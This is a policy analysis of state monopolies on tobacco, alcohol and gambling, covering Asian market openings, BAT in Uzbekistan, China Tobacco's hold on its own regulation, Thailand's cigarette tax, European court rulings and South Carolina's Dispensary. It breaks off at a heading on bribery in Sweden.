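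A monopoly would turn this campaign down, because it would spend $1 million to earn $400,000. But a monopoly also keeps all the profit from new smokers. If a different campaign brought in $1.2 million from new smokers and nothing from other brands, the monopoly would run it, but a company with a quarter of the market would not, because it would earn only $300,000. A monopoly that wants to sell more can therefore have a stronger reason than a competing company to recruit new customers.

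Tobacco companies told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for the US Congress, that advertising only affects which brand people smoke, according to GAO's *Trade and Health Issues* (1990). If they were right, a cigarette monopoly would have no reason to advertise.

### Four Asian markets open

Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand offer the best test, because all four had closed markets dominated by state tobacco companies and opened them within a few years of one another. Thailand's monopoly was the only legal seller of manufactured tobacco from 1939 to 1991, according to *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*. Japan's monopoly began in 1898. It formally ended in 1985, according to *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) and Japanese anti-tobacco measures*, but its successor, Japan Tobacco, still had little foreign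 competition.

Americans were smoking less, and US cigarette companies wanted new customers. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government act against foreign trade barriers it considers unfair, if necessary with sanctions. Under pressure from the US government using this law, Japan and Taiwan agreed to open their markets in 1986 and South Korea agreed in May 1988, while Thailand held out until 1990.

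Most of the monopolies had advertised little, if at all, and GAO found little evidence that anyone had aimed cigarette advertising at women or other particular groups before the markets opened. This changed quickly in Japan, where American companies brought in sophisticated campaigns and Japan Tobacco responded with more and better advertising. In a large district that includes Tokyo, cigarette commercials rose from 138th in total air time before the opening to 16th in 1987 and 11th in 1989.

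For *International Trade* (1992), GAO asked three governments what their tobacco monopolies had spent on advertising and promotion. South Korea's monopoly spent about $425,000 in 1987, the year before the country's market opened. It then spent about $1 million in 1988, $3 million in 1989 and $3.1 million in 1990, more than seven times the 1987 figure. It also introduced the women's cigarettes Lilac, Jade and Rose, while its American rivals sold Finesse and Virginia Slims.

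Taiwan's monopoly spent less than $100,000 a year on marketing before the country opened to foreign brands and, according to the authorities, spent no more afterwards. Yet American brands had won 9 per cent of the Taiwanese market by 1990, compared with 2 per cent in South Korea. So the arrival of rivals doesn't force a state company into a marketing race. The spending figures come from the governments, though, and Taiwan's authorities may have had reason to understate theirs, because they were then blaming American companies for encouraging people to smoke. Japan's government refused to give any figures, calling them industrial secrets.

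The extra advertising resulted from the trade agreements as well as from rivalry, because the agreements affected what the law allowed. South Korea had banned nearly all cigarette advertising in 1987, and its agreement with the United States let some of it back in. In 1988 Taiwan tried to amend its own agreement so it could ban promotions and magazine advertisements, citing a study that found more women and young people smoking since the market opened. American officials objected that a ban would make US cigarettes less competitive. They also suspected Taiwan of raising the subject to avoid talking about taxes.

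Thailand banned cigarette advertising before it let in foreign brands. Its government ordered the tobacco monopoly to stop advertising in April 1988, extended the ban to everyone in February 1989, and kept it after foreign brands came in. Companies seem to have found ways round it. Thai officials complained of billboards for Winston while shops could not legally sell foreign cigarettes, and later of cigarette logos on clothes and in television programmes. Even so, a government could admit competitors without permitting an open advertising race.

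### Did people smoke more?

The most alarming figures are for South Korean teenagers. One private survey found that smoking rose from 18.4 per cent in 1988 to 29.8 per cent in 1989 among boys, and from 1.6 to 8.7 per cent among girls. These would be extraordinary increases for a single year, and differences between the two samples may explain part of them.

The pattern is less clear among adults. The share of Korean men who smoked had already risen from 68 per cent in 1982 to 74 per cent in 1987, before the market opened. Incomes were rising fast, and more women were earning their own money. In Japan, the share of men who smoked fell from 76.2 per cent in 1975 to 61.2 per cent in 1988, even though cigarette commercials had multiplied by then. GAO could not establish whether American companies were targeting children or non-smokers, and concluded that nobody could isolate advertising as a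 cause of people starting to smoke.

The economists Chaloupka and Laixuthai, in *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, tried to isolate the effect of the openings. They used yearly figures from 1970 to 1991 for ten Asian countries, the four that opened and six that went on restricting foreign cigarettes. Their fixed-effects models measure changes within each country, so lasting differences between countries, such as a stronger taboo on women smoking, don't distort the result. They estimated that cigarette consumption per person in the four countries in 1991 was nearly 10 per cent higher than it would have been if the markets had stayed closed.

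This can be true even though smoking was falling in Japan, since it might have fallen faster if the market had stayed closed. But a country's baseline only accounts for differences that stay the same over time. If something else changed in the four countries around the time their markets opened, and the models did not account for it, the estimate would include its effect too.

The 10 per cent figure also includes the effects of everything that came with the opening. *Licit Trade in Tobacco Products*, a chapter in a monograph from the US National Cancer Institute and WHO, reports that Chaloupka and Laixuthai thought lower prices, more marketing or both could explain the increase. The marketing race's share of the 10 per cent is therefore unknown.

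Studies of more countries also link trade with smoking, but they are less directly relevant to the question. The chapter describes a study of 42 countries from 1970 to 1995, which found that people smoked more as imports grew relative to the economy, though only in low- and middle-income countries. Another study of more than 80 countries found a similar link, but its measure of openness to foreign investment had no significant association with smoking.

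The chapter's estimates vary widely. A 10 per cent rise in imports as a share of the economy is associated with 0.7 per cent more smoking in one dataset and about 5 per cent more in another, which covers a shorter and more recent period. Imports here include all goods and services, so a country that bought more foreign machinery would count as more open even if it had a cigarette monopoly.

A study of Southeast Asia from 1999 to 2012 found no clear link between freer trade and tobacco consumption. According to the abstract reproduced in *Trade Liberalization and Tobacco Control*, tobacco trade grew modestly in some countries, but the effects on consumption and cigarette affordability were mixed. The study suggests that freer trade made little difference because international tobacco companies had already spread throughout the region. Tobacco control had also generally improved.

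This doesn't contradict Chaloupka and Laixuthai, because lowering a tariff in a market where Philip Morris already advertises is a much smaller change than letting the first foreign brand into a closed one. But it does suggest that the damage from opening a market isn't automatic or endless, particularly if governments tighten the rules at the same time.

### Monopolies that went abroad

Losing its protected home market turned Japan Tobacco into an international competitor. Its international arm has bought the Africa Leaf Company in Malawi, Haggar Cigarette in Sudan and 75 per cent of the formerly state-owned Tanzania Cigarette Company, according to *Disentangling regional trade agreements, trade flows and tobacco affordability in sub-Saharan Africa*. In Ethiopia it bought 40 per cent of the state tobacco monopoly for $510 million in 2016 and another 30 per cent for $434 million the next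 year, as *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’* reports.

China has kept its domestic tobacco monopoly, but in 2005 it began restructuring its cigarette industry to compete internationally, and *Licit Trade in Tobacco Products* predicts that China will become a larger exporter. A national monopoly removes rivals only within its own country, so the same company can still join a marketing race abroad.

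### Privatisation in the former Soviet Union

The Soviet republics had state-owned tobacco industries when the union collapsed in 1991. International companies moved in quickly and by 2000 had invested heavily in ten of the fifteen new countries. Between 1991 and 2000, cigarette production grew by 96 per cent in those ten countries and by 11 per cent in the other five. Consumption across the region rose by 40 per cent, mostly in the countries with foreign investment.

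In *Tobacco and Transition*, the public health researcher Gilmore (2005) concludes that the investment increased smoking, but only tentatively, because these countries had poor statistics and were coping with hyperinflation, new currencies and in some cases war. The companies also chose where to invest, and would naturally have preferred places where they expected sales to grow.

Gilmore also analysed a 2001 survey of more than 18,000 people in eight of the countries. Most men smoked in nearly all of them, so the figures for women are more revealing. The table shows the women's figures alongside the ownership of each country's tobacco industry and the minimum known foreign investment in it up to 2000.

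| Country | Tobacco industry | Foreign tobacco investment | Women aged 18–29 who smoked | Women over 60 who smoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Privatised | $1,719 million | 30.6% | 2.5% |
| Kazakhstan | Privatised | $440 million | 16.1% | 0.4% |
| Ukraine | Privatised | $153 million | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| Armenia | Privatised | $8 million | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Georgia | Privatised | None | 5.8% | 3.4% |
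| Kyrgyzstan | Privatised | No data | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Moldova | State-owned | None | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Belarus | State-owned | None | 30.4% | 0.9% |

Gilmore thinks that the pattern of smoking among women reflects the companies' activity. The first three rows fit this explanation, but Belarus does not. It kept its tobacco industry state-owned and attracted no foreign tobacco investment, but this did not keep young women from smoking. They smoked about as much as young women in Russia, perhaps because imported brands and foreign fashions reached them anyway.

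### British American Tobacco in Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan replaced a state monopoly with a largely private one. In 1994 British American Tobacco (BAT) formed a joint venture with the government that gave BAT a monopoly on making cigarettes there. Litigation in the United States later forced the company to release internal documents describing its plans for the monopoly.

BAT's marketing staff had visited Uzbekistan in July 1993 and noticed a single electronic billboard, which alternated between Kent and Lucky Strike. They saw the market as almost untouched. Gilmore found that BAT expected annual cigarette sales in Uzbekistan to grow 45 per cent by 1999, from 22 billion to 32 billion. The plan had consumption per person rising 18 per cent, from 1,100 to 1,300 cigarettes a year, so some of the growth would come from a larger population. BAT intended to reach women through menthol and lighter brands,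 and also listed young people and city dwellers among its targets.

These plans depended on being free to advertise. But as BAT was completing the deal, it learned that the country's chief sanitary doctor had banned tobacco advertising, banned smoking in public places and required health warnings. *British American Tobacco's erosion of health legislation in Uzbekistan* (Gilmore, Collin and McKee, 2006) describes how the company held up its investment until a voluntary advertising code replaced the ban. The doctor had refused to give way, so the matter had gone to President Karimov. The government also dropped the ban on smoking in colleges and universities, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study reveals how BAT lobbied to kill off groundbreaking tobacco legislation* (2006).

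Tobacco advertising was everywhere in Uzbekistan from the mid-1990s. Cigarette sales rose by 50.5 per cent between 1990 and 1996, and by 1999 BAT had more than 70 per cent of the market. The rise in sales is weak evidence of advertising's effect, because the period measured starts four years before the deal and BAT had also persuaded the government to halve the cigarette excise tax. There are no accurate data on how many Uzbeks took up smoking.

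The documents are better evidence of motive. BAT made advertising central to its plan for a much larger market, so it evidently believed that a dominant seller could increase smoking by advertising. Some of the advertising was probably aimed at competitors, since BAT monopolised production rather than sales and worried about imported Marlboros. But if BAT had believed that advertising only moves smokers between brands, it would have had little reason to make it central to the plan.

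In a wider review, Gilmore, Fooks and McKee find that privatising tobacco companies generally leads to more marketing, better distribution, lower prices and more smoking, and that people start younger. They also report that private owners lobby hard against tobacco control. In most of these cases, ownership, competition and the pressure to sell changed together. Uzbekistan is useful because the marketing arrived with the private owner but without competition in manufacturing.

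### Brand neutrality, and what it leaves out

Sweden's alcohol monopoly, Systembolaget, has no rival chain of liquor shops and does not aim to sell more. It may not favour one producer's drinks over another's. It chooses many new products through blind tastings, and it can't sell a brewery the best shelf space or run a special offer on the brewery's beer. It advertises, but mainly to explain why the monopoly exists and to remind people of its age limit.

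The brand neutrality of Sweden's alcohol retail monopoly comes as much from trade law as from health policy. The European Court of Justice upheld the monopoly in 1997 largely because it treated Swedish and foreign drinks alike. A shop could follow that rule and still promote every drink equally hard, so only the monopoly's public health mandate prevents a general push to sell more.

A retail monopoly removes competition between retailers, but producers still compete with one another, even when the shops treat brands neutrally, unless the state restricts that too. In 2003 a Swedish court ruled that the country's ban on advertising alcohol in magazines was disproportionate, and wine and beer makers have since been able to advertise in print. They have good reason to, because a drink that sells well gets into more of Systembolaget's shops.

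In Sweden's gambling market, by contrast, private companies could get licences for online betting and casino games from January 2019. The new law required their marketing to be "moderate" and limited each company to one bonus offer per customer. Swedes still saw so much gambling advertising that within months ministers were threatening tighter limits.

The end of the monopoly explains only part of this. Foreign gambling companies had been advertising heavily to Swedes for years before 2019, largely on television channels broadcast from Britain. The race began when the state could no longer keep rivals out, and the new law licensed companies that were already competing. Norway faced the same foreign companies but kept its monopoly and banned their advertising.

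### Monopolies that advertise anyway

American state lotteries show that a monopoly can still market heavily. Each is the only legal lottery of its kind in its state, and together they spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on advertising. They compete with casinos, sports betting and neighbouring states' lotteries, but much of their advertising simply encourages people to play. States created them to raise money, and their managers are accountable for how much they raise. The Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive advertising don't apply to them because they are state agencies.

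Gustav III's crown taverns were a much earlier case of a monopoly that pushed sales to raise revenue.

The main evidence that monopolies did prevent marketing races comes from the Asian tobacco monopolies. They too were valuable to their treasuries, yet most of them hardly advertised until American companies arrived. Having no rivals clearly reduced advertising there, but this doesn't show that the monopolies restrained smoking. About seven in ten Korean men already smoked, so there were few left to recruit, and the Korean monopoly began making brands for women only once it had competitors.

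Systembolaget, by contrast, has always had competition. Swedes can buy weaker beer from grocers and bring home any amount of alcohol from Denmark and Germany for their own use, yet the monopoly doesn't run price promotions to win them back. The lack of a sales goal is therefore the more important of the two conditions. A monopoly without rivals will still advertise if it wants to sell more and thinks advertising will work, while a seller with no reason to increase sales doesn't have to respond to a rival's advertising. But it can't stop the rival from advertising, which took a ban in both Thailand and Norway.

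## Does a government that profits from a harmful product still restrain it?

Some governments do, but much depends on who makes the decisions. Norway removed slot machines that helped pay for its charities, and Thailand requires plain packaging on cigarettes that its finance ministry sells. In China, the tobacco monopoly writes many of the tobacco rules, and smoking has barely fallen in twenty years.

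A government that both profits from a product and sets the rules for it has a conflict of interest, known as the owner-regulator conflict. Public health researchers have developed three views of this conflict, mainly by studying state-owned tobacco companies. Some think it is intrinsic, so a government that owns a cigarette maker will always tend to protect it. Others think it depends on institutions, especially on whether the same officials run the company and write the health rules. The least common view is that a government could change its company's goals so that the company itself worked to reduce smoking.

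### The case that the conflict is intrinsic

Every government that taxes cigarettes profits from them. One that also owns the manufacturer loses some profit when a tax increase reduces sales, but it can still gain overall. Suppose smokers buy 100 packs at 10 yuan each, of which 6 yuan is tax and 2 yuan is the manufacturer's profit. The government adds 1 yuan of tax per pack, the price rises by 10 per cent and sales fall by 7 per cent. Tax revenue rises from 600 to 651 yuan, while the manufacturer's profit falls from 200 to 186 yuan. A government that owns the manufacturer gains 37 yuan overall, compared with 51 yuan for one that only collects the tax.

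Suppose the government bans smoking in restaurants instead, and this also reduces sales by 7 per cent. The government loses 42 yuan in tax whoever owns the maker, and another 14 yuan if it owns the maker.

A government that cares only about money should therefore like tobacco taxes and dislike smoking bans and health warnings. Ownership makes bans and warnings cost the government more, but most of what it loses is tax revenue. Ownership matters more when the officials in charge answer for the company's results, because they see even the profitable tax rise as a loss of 14 yuan.

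In Russia, liquor revenue was large enough to influence policy for centuries. In the 1850s, when merchants still bought the right to collect it, the state got more than a third of its income from drink. Peasants in many provinces swore off vodka in 1858 and 1859, partly because of its high price and poor quality. The government banned their temperance pledges and sent troops against crowds that attacked taverns.

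Russia's finance minister, Sergei Witte, began a state monopoly on vodka sales in 1895, saying that it would make drinking more orderly. His ministry also supervised the official temperance committees, so it sold vodka while campaigning against drunkenness. By 1913 the monopoly took in about 900 million roubles a year, or 26 per cent of state revenue, before subtracting the cost of making and selling the vodka.

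Nicholas II gave up the income from Russia's state vodka monopoly in 1914, but the Soviet government rebuilt it. In 1930 Stalin wrote to his colleague Molotov that the country should make as much vodka as possible to pay for a larger army. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev cut alcohol production and raised prices. By 1987 life expectancy for Russian men was about three years higher than in 1984. But the budget lost billions of roubles, people distilled their own alcohol, and the campaign ended within a few years. A government that depends on revenue from a harmful product can evidently restrain it, but the lost revenue makes the restraint hard to keep up.

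International law also supports the intrinsic view. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty agreed in 2003, requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) credits much of the progress against smoking to governments that saw a fundamental conflict between tobacco companies' interests and public health, and refused partnerships with the industry.

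The treaty's guidelines nevertheless let a government keep its tobacco company as long as the investment doesn't stop it from carrying out the treaty in full. The business ethicist Malan (2020), in *Behind a smokescreen*, calls this circular, because the treaty requires a government to keep the industry's interests out of its policies, and a government that owns a tobacco company has those interests itself. A foundation funded by Philip Morris International, which competes with state companies, commissioned the report behind Malan's article. The argument doesn't depend on who paid for it, but it relies on a government acting as a single body. If one ministry owns the company and another sets health policy, the policy may still be protected.

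Owning only part of a company can create the same conflict, which matters for proposals to give the public a stake in AI firms. The Examination found that Japan's foreign ministry has complained about higher tobacco taxes in Bangladesh that affected Japan Tobacco International. In Bangladesh, senior officials sit on the board of British American Tobacco's local company. People interviewed for *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* thought this helped explain the industry's favourable taxes. They also pointed out that a former director of the company later chaired the national tax board. These are interviewees' opinions, and they don't prove that the company influenced tax policy.

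Even if owning a tobacco company inevitably gives a government a conflict of interest, selling the company may not help. Smoking tended to rise after governments privatised their tobacco companies, and private companies also fight health laws. The American tobacco industry delayed reforms for decades without any state ownership.

### China Tobacco and its regulator

The China National Tobacco Corporation shares its leaders, staff and headquarters with its regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration. In 2022 its profits and taxes brought the central government 1.44 trillion yuan ($213 billion), according to The Examination's *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*. That was about 7 per cent of government revenue and nearly equal to the defence budget.

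China Tobacco began working to weaken the WHO's tobacco treaty before it was adopted. From 2001 its executives belonged to the Chinese delegation to the negotiations. The company proposed 128 changes to the draft, and the government adopted 51 of them in its negotiating position. Company staff then helped check the Chinese translation, which has a word meaning "should" in 68 places where the English has "shall". China Tobacco's executives took credit for the translation changes in a 2006 book, which is why so much is known about the campaign.

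The committee China set up to carry out the treaty included the company, its parent ministry, which is responsible for industry, and the health ministry. The industry ministry chaired the committee until 2018. The National Health Commission has since taken the lead on tobacco control, but the monopoly administration still shares responsibility for carrying it out, according to the Global Tobacco Index, which tracks the industry's influence on governments.

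These positions gave China Tobacco something close to a veto. In 2014 the government published a draft law banning smoking in indoor public places nationwide. All ministries had to approve it, and China Tobacco and its parent ministry refused. Health campaigners sought city bans instead. In August 2020 the head of China Tobacco visited the leaders of Chongqing, a municipality of 32 million people that was preparing a ban. The law Chongqing passed the next month let restaurants, hotels and bars set aside smoking areas. When the city of Xining passed a full ban later that year, China Tobacco dismissed its top executive there, according to two people in public health who spoke to The Examination.

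By 2023, 16 per cent of China's population lived under smoking bans that met the treaty's standard, short of the government's target of 30 per cent by 2022. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of Chinese adults using tobacco fell from 27 to 26 per cent, while the share worldwide fell from 34 to 23 per cent.

China Tobacco's regulatory powers also cover its competitors. It gained authority over e-cigarettes in 2021, when private companies made most of them. The next year it banned fruit-flavoured vapes but went on selling fruit-flavoured cigarettes. In 2024 it gained exclusive authority over industrial policy for e-cigarettes, according to Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025). It also decides which health warnings go on its own packs, and those warnings still have no pictures.

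China fits both the intrinsic and the institutional view. In a report released soon after Xi Jinping became president, researchers at the Communist Party's main training school wrote that tobacco revenue was the fundamental reason for the government's slow progress on tobacco control. They also recommended separating the company from the regulator and ending the monopoly. Separating them would leave the treasury just as dependent on tobacco tax, though the health ministry would no longer need the cigarette maker's consent.

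The government has sometimes acted against China Tobacco's interests. After an early tax rise, the company absorbed the cost and left shop prices unchanged. A later tax rise, during Xi's first term, raised prices by an average of 11 per cent, and sales fell by nearly 8 per cent. The invented example above, in which sales respond to price about as strongly, suggests why the treasury could accept a tax rise more easily than a smoking ban.

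### Thailand keeps its company off the committee

The Tobacco Authority of Thailand (TOAT) belongs to the Ministry of Finance, but a separate committee under the health ministry sets tobacco control policy. By law, no one from a ministry or agency with a conflict of interest may sit on that committee. The government has raised tobacco taxes and required graphic warnings and plain packs. TOAT's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022.

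This is the main evidence for the institutional view, but it is weaker than it looks. A company's sales can fall because people buy fewer cigarettes or because they buy another company's:

company's sales = total legal sales × company's share of them

*A Study of Efficient Formulation of Excise Tax Policy on Tobacco* (Patchimnan and Patchimnan, 2022) reports that TOAT's market share fell from 79 per cent in 2017 to 55 per cent in 2020. If those were also its shares in 2013 and 2022, total legal sales fell by only 28 per cent (0.5 × 79 ÷ 55 = 0.72). Euromonitor, a market research firm, reports that TOAT regained first place from Philip Morris in 2023, so its share in 2022 was probably below half. If it was 45 per cent, total legal sales fell by only 12 per cent. These estimates are rough because the two sources may measure market share differently, but lost share could easily explain at least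 half of the decline in TOAT's sales.

In 2018, the company sold 10.3 billion fewer cigarettes than the year before, a fall of 36 per cent, while total legal sales fell by 15 per cent. Importers' sales rose by 4.9 billion, nearly half of what the company lost. Some of its other customers may have quit, but Patchimnan and Patchimnan think some switched to smuggled cigarettes or to loose tobacco, which was far cheaper.

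Legal sales overstate the fall in smoking because they leave out illegal tobacco. *The Structural Design of Tobacco Control and the Shadow Economy* (Schneider and Asllani, 2026) cites estimates that illegal tobacco costs Thailand $560 million to $920 million a year, equal to about 39 per cent of its tobacco tax revenue. Euromonitor found that the number of smokers fell in 2022 and 2023 after rising during the pandemic.

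Thailand's separation of powers also has a large gap. The health committee doesn't set taxes. The finance ministry, which owns TOAT, sets them through its Excise Department.

Tax rises had already done less than they should have to make cigarettes more expensive. Thailand raised its cigarette tax four times between 2007 and 2016, from 79 to 90 per cent of the factory price. But average prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat or fell between 2009 and 2016, according to *Association between tobacco control policies and hospital admissions for acute myocardial infarction*. The study attributes this to cheap new brands that companies had introduced.

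In September 2017 the Thai government began to tax cigarettes on their retail price. It charged 20 per cent on packs costing up to 60 baht (about $2) and 40 per cent on more expensive ones, plus a fixed amount per cigarette. Patchimnan and Patchimnan write that the Excise Department chose two rates to help the state company, which sold mostly cheap cigarettes. The plan backfired when importers cut some of their prices to 60 baht to qualify for the lower rate. The company told reporters that it expected its yearly profit to fall from 7–9 billion baht to 200–300 million baht.

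The government had planned a single cigarette tax rate of 40 per cent from October 2019. The Bangkok Post's *Cigarette tax hike likely pushed to 2021* reports that the finance ministry informally agreed to a two-year delay because the higher tax would hurt the company's sales and its plans to buy leaf from Thai farmers. In October 2021, the government raised the tax but kept a two-rate system. The rates are now 25 per cent for packs priced up to 72 baht and 42 per cent for more expensive packs, the head of the Excise Department told a parliamentary committee in July 2026, according to RYT9's *สรรพสามิต แจง กมธ.งบฯ เร่งแผนปรับโครงสร้างภาษีบุหรี่อัตราเดียว*.

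TOAT's governor argued against a single cigarette tax rate in a February 2024 TOAT press release, saying it would not control smuggling. In August 2026 the Excise Department was still only planning one, according to The Star's *Thailand plans single cigarette tax and tighter export controls* (2026).

The delay has probably cost the treasury money. The public health professor ศิริโชติรัตน์ (2026) estimates the effects of several single rates in *ภาษีสรรพสามิตยาสูบ*, an article on Thailand's tobacco tax. At 42 per cent, with the fixed tax unchanged, yearly sales would fall by 242 million packs, or 18 per cent, and tax revenue would rise by 13.8 billion baht, more than the state company's whole profit in a good year. At 25 per cent, sales would rise slightly and revenue would fall by 0.9 billion baht. The higher rate could raise less than estimated if more smokers turned to smuggled cigarettes.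 Still, protecting the company seems to have harmed both health and public finances.

Protections for smokers at home don't extend to smokers abroad. The Tobacco Authority of Thailand's (TOAT) cigarette exports grew from 10 million baht in 2022 to 800 million in 2025, and it was aiming for 1.2 billion in 2026, according to Bangkok Post's *Tobacco Authority of Thailand targets B1.2bn in export revenue* (2026). Its largest foreign market is Myanmar.

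### Could a state company work to sell less?

Thailand protects health policy from its tobacco company but hasn't given the company a health goal. Some researchers want to go further and use state ownership to phase out smoking. They argue that a private tobacco company's directors have a duty to make money for its shareholders, whereas a government can give its own company any purpose. Scott Hogg, a doctor who has studied state tobacco companies, told The Examination that governments could use their control over the supply for health just as they have used it for profit.

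Proposals for a non-profit cigarette seller usually take the Nordic alcohol monopolies as their model. The seller could limit shops and hours in the same way, and over time make cigarettes harder to get. The idea is almost untested for tobacco. Vietnam came closest in 2007, when it capped the leaf grown for its own market and gave health as a reason. But it also invested heavily in tobacco production and promised to export any leaf above the cap.

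A cigarette maker is also harder to shrink than a chain of shops. In 2018 TOAT, then called the Thailand Tobacco Monopoly, employed more than 3,000 people and ran a hospital. It had to buy Thai leaf for more than the market price, according to Bangkok Post's *Tobacco Monopoly feels the burn from new excise rates*. When sales fell, it planned to buy 40 per cent less leaf. Farmers, staff and patients would have reason to oppose a plan to sell fewer cigarettes. Systembolaget, by contrast, has no vineyards or breweries to support.

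Giving a company a health goal is most realistic when the company only sells the product and no powerful group depends on its profits. The Gothenburg system met only the first condition, because the towns came to have a stake in the profits.

### Charities that live on gambling

Gambling monopolies often give their profits to charities, sport and the arts. This makes gambling more acceptable to the public and gives organisations that might otherwise criticise it a reason to keep quiet. The money may not increase a cause's total funding. If a government planned to spend 100 million euros on sport and a lottery brings in 30 million for it, the government can cut its own contribution to 70 million and spend the other 30 million elsewhere.

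Norway faced this problem when it decided to remove its private slot machines. The operators had shared their takings with charities, including the Norwegian Red Cross, and some of these charities would have lost a large part of their income under the government's plan.

The state covered some of that loss while there were no machines, and then gave the charities a share of Norsk Tipping's surplus. Under the current rules, 64 per cent of the money for good causes goes to sport, 18 per cent to culture and 18 per cent to humanitarian and social organisations. Rossow and Hansen think that compensating the charities helped to make the restrictions politically possible.

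Compensation removed the charities' reason to defend the old slot machines but left them with a financial interest in gambling as a whole. If Norsk Tipping's distributed surplus falls by a billion kroner, humanitarian and social organisations lose 180 million. A fixed grant from the ordinary budget would have avoided this dependence, but charities might reasonably fear that a later government would cut it.

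Finland has tried that alternative. Its law used to reserve the monopoly's profits for causes such as sport, culture, science and social work. Since 2024 the profits have gone into the general budget, where those causes compete with other spending. The government has since cut grants to health and welfare organisations. The budget change reduced the recipients' stake in gambling, but the treasury still has a stake.

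### The European courts' consistency test

When a government in Europe says its monopoly exists to protect people, judges may have to decide whether its behaviour supports the claim, because foreign companies can challenge a monopoly that shuts them out. European Union law lets a government restrict trade for reasons such as health or public order. It doesn't let a government restrict trade to raise money, though revenue is acceptable as a side effect.

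The best-known alcohol case is *Franzén*, the 1997 judgment that upheld Systembolaget's monopoly. The case began when a Swedish shopkeeper deliberately sold wine without a licence. The European Court of Justice accepted that the monopoly was meant to protect public health, but rejected Sweden's costly system of import licences. The judges did not require Sweden to prove that the monopoly reduced drinking.

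The Court looked more closely at what a restriction achieved in *Rosengren* (2007), a case about Swedes who had ordered wine from abroad. Sweden banned people from importing alcohol this way and said the ban limited drinking. But customers could ask Systembolaget to import the same bottles for them. The Court concluded that the ban mainly protected Systembolaget's position as a sales channel, and ruled against the ban.

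The consistency test comes from a gambling case, *Gambelli* (2003), in which Italy had prosecuted people who collected bets for a British bookmaker without an Italian licence. Italy said that it restricted betting to protect public order, but it was also expanding its own betting and lotteries to raise money. The Court ruled that restrictions must limit betting "in a consistent and systematic manner". A state that encourages people to gamble to raise public revenue can't justify shutting out competitors by saying that people should gamble less.

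A national court applying the test must decide whether the government has an acceptable aim, such as preventing addiction or fraud, and whether its actions, including its advertising and its treatment of other games, serve that aim consistently. It must also decide whether a less restrictive rule could achieve as much and whether the policy treats foreign firms fairly.

The test doesn't always require total gambling to fall. In *Placanica* (2007) the Court accepted that a state might expand legal gambling, and advertise it to some extent, to draw players away from illegal operators. This channelisation argument weakens the test, because a government that wants more revenue can usually cite illegal competitors as a reason to expand. Later judgments required the advertising to be moderate and no more than is needed to draw players to legal operators.

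Germany failed to meet this standard. Its states had a monopoly on sports betting and lotteries, and they said the monopoly prevented addiction. But they advertised their lotteries heavily, and governments allowed casinos and slot machines, which are more addictive, to expand. In *Stoß* and *Carmen Media* (2010), the European Court of Justice told German courts that they could find the monopoly inconsistent with its stated aim on these grounds. Most of the states agreed in 2012 to license private sports betting firms.

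In 2007 the EFTA Court upheld Norway's plan to give Norsk Tipping the sole right to run slot machines. Norway isn't in the EU but follows many of the same trade rules, which this court interprets. The court thought a monopoly under effective public control would deal with addiction better than commercial operators, or than charities that relied on the machines for part of their income. Norway's case was stronger because it was removing the private machines and replacing them with far fewer.

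The consistency test is useful because the judges don't share in the profits. But they examine policies rather than results, so a monopoly can pass without evidence that it has reduced harm. The penalty is also odd, because a government that fails may have to admit competitors, which could increase gambling further. The government can avoid admitting them by becoming stricter, but Germany's states chose to open the market.

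### Who owns it, who sets policy and where the money goes

The Swedish and Icelandic alcohol monopolies show that a government need not keep the company away from its finance ministry, even though the ministry has an obvious reason to want sales. In Thailand, the damage arose because the ministry that owned the cigarette company also controlled the cigarette tax. The company's owner should not control any rule that greatly affects its sales, including tax.

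China Tobacco's seat on the policy committee and the need for its consent to new laws were also harmful. A company can give evidence to a committee without having a vote on it. But separating ownership from policymaking is not always necessary. Norway's culture ministry owns Norsk Tipping, makes gambling policy and oversees much of the sport and culture spending that gambling funds. Norway still removed its slot machines, helped by public concern about addiction. A regulator separate from the company has since fined it repeatedly, although that regulator answers to the same ministry.

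The amount of money matters, and so does how it reaches the state. Russia's treasury could hardly do without a quarter of its revenue, whereas Systembolaget's dividend is a tiny part of the Swedish budget. Thailand's tobacco company sends 88 per cent of its net profit to the state, according to its own figures (โรงงานยาสูบ, 2017). The Thai government also charges cigarette makers an extra 2 per cent on top of the tobacco tax to fund health promotion. That levy depends on tax rather than profit, so raising the tax increases the health fund's income, provided that sales don't fall too far, but is more likely to reduce the company's profit.

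## How corrupt, costly and short-lived have state monopolies been?

The people who run a monopoly day to day decide what it stocks and who may buy it, which can give them a conflict of interest of their own. Officials in South Carolina, Sweden and Oregon abused that power for personal gain. Pennsylvania's state liquor shops cost about twice as much to run as private ones. Yet most alcohol monopolies have lasted for decades, and governments have scaled them back more often than abolished them.

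### South Carolina's Dispensary

In 1892 South Carolina was close to adopting prohibition when its governor, Benjamin Tillman, pressed the legislature to create a state liquor monopoly instead. He based it on European models and said it would promote temperance and clean up politics, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Dispensary*. From 1893 only government shops, called dispensaries, could sell liquor. A state board appointed county boards, which appointed the shopkeepers, so politicians had hundreds of jobs to hand out. The state, county and town shared the profits, so all three gained from higher sales.

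The state also bought liquor centrally, so a distiller who won over a few officials could supply dispensaries across South Carolina. Rumours of kickbacks spread early. A former governor, John Gary Evans, told investigators that he had heard of whiskey firms paying rebates to a dispensary official, but had no direct evidence. In 1905 a legislative committee took testimony around the state. *Dispensary Scandal* (1905), a newspaper report of its Spartanburg hearing, gives a witness's account of bribery in the local shops.

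Because of the scandal, the legislature closed the state system in 1907, ending central buying, but it let counties keep their own dispensaries. Six did, and their trade was so large that six more counties had joined them by 1913. Public selling lasted until voters chose prohibition in 1915.

### Bribes for shelf space in Sweden

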